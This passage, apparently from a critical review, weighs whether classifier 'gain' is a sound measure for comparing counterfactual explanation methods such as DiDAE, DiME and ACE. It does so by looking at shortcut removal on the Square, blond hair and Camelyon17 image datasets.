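DiDAE had the highest gain on two of the three datasets. On blond hair, however, it had a considerable advantage, because its dictionary contained just two directions, which the researchers had fitted to labels for blond hair and for gender. The correct feature and the shortcut were therefore already separated, while the other methods had to find them. The Camelyon17 comparison is fairer, because that dictionary came from a sparse autoencoder trained without labels, and DiDAE edited the two directions with the most weight in the stand-in. But its lead there is uncertain, because its four runs varied widely and SCE was run only once.

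DiME's gain of 69.1 percent on Square is hard to reconcile with the 9.3 percent that Bender and colleagues reported in the SCE paper. One difference in protocol is that the earlier classifier started from pretrained weights and the later one from scratch.

That can't be the whole explanation. In January, Bender and Morik (2026) presented a preliminary version of DiDAE in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*. They also trained the classifier from scratch, with the same 98 percent match between shortcut and label, and DiME's gain was zero. Both versions take their repair settings from *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies*, in which Bender and colleagues found that DiME left accuracy on Square unchanged at 51.1 percent.

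DiME's edits did not become much more successful either. About 9 percent transferred to the copy in the SCE paper, 6 percent in January and 8 percent in October. But the amount the classifier learned from them changed. Chance is an unlikely reason, because the four October runs differed by only a few points. Unlike the January version, the October paper describes filters that remove unsuccessful and unrealistic edits before they reach the teacher, and a fixed budget of 800 training counterfactuals. These could matter, but none of the papers tests their effect, so the published protocols do not explain the difference.

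ACE's result suggests that repair on Square may be close to all or nothing. Its average gain and standard deviation are both 38.8, as they would be if two of four runs gained about 78 percent and the other two gained nothing. If so, a small change in the procedure might turn a complete failure into a large gain.

### Why the authors read gain first

Bender and colleagues nevertheless give gain more weight than any other measure. They argue that the other measures all depend on neural networks, namely the classifier, its copy and a network that measures the features. An adversarial pattern that fools every network trained on the same data would make an edit look successful on all of them, even if a viewer could learn nothing from it. They suspect that this explains part of SCE's high transfer rate on faces, because many of its edits add masks and textures that don't look like a real face.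 Gain avoids this problem, they argue, because a meaningless edit "teaches the student nothing", where the student is the classifier being repaired.

They are right that the other measures can be fooled, but the claim about gain is too strong. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarially altered images, labeled with the class the alteration suggested, and those networks classified many ordinary images correctly. Networks can therefore learn from changes that mean nothing to a person, though the experiment doesn't show whether such changes would help remove a shortcut.

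The Square results show a more practical weakness of gain as a measure. DiDAE's edits transferred to the copy about ten times as often as DiME's, yet its gain was only eight points higher. The researchers concede that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset. An investigator looking at DiME's counterfactuals would mostly see failed edits, which could not be inferred from the gain. Gain also depends on technical choices unrelated to the explanation. When the researchers changed only how DiDAE computes the second code, its gain on Square rose from 79.2 to 88.6 percent, a larger difference than that between DiDAE and DiME. They propose a study in which people would judge unselected counterfactuals without knowing which method produced them.
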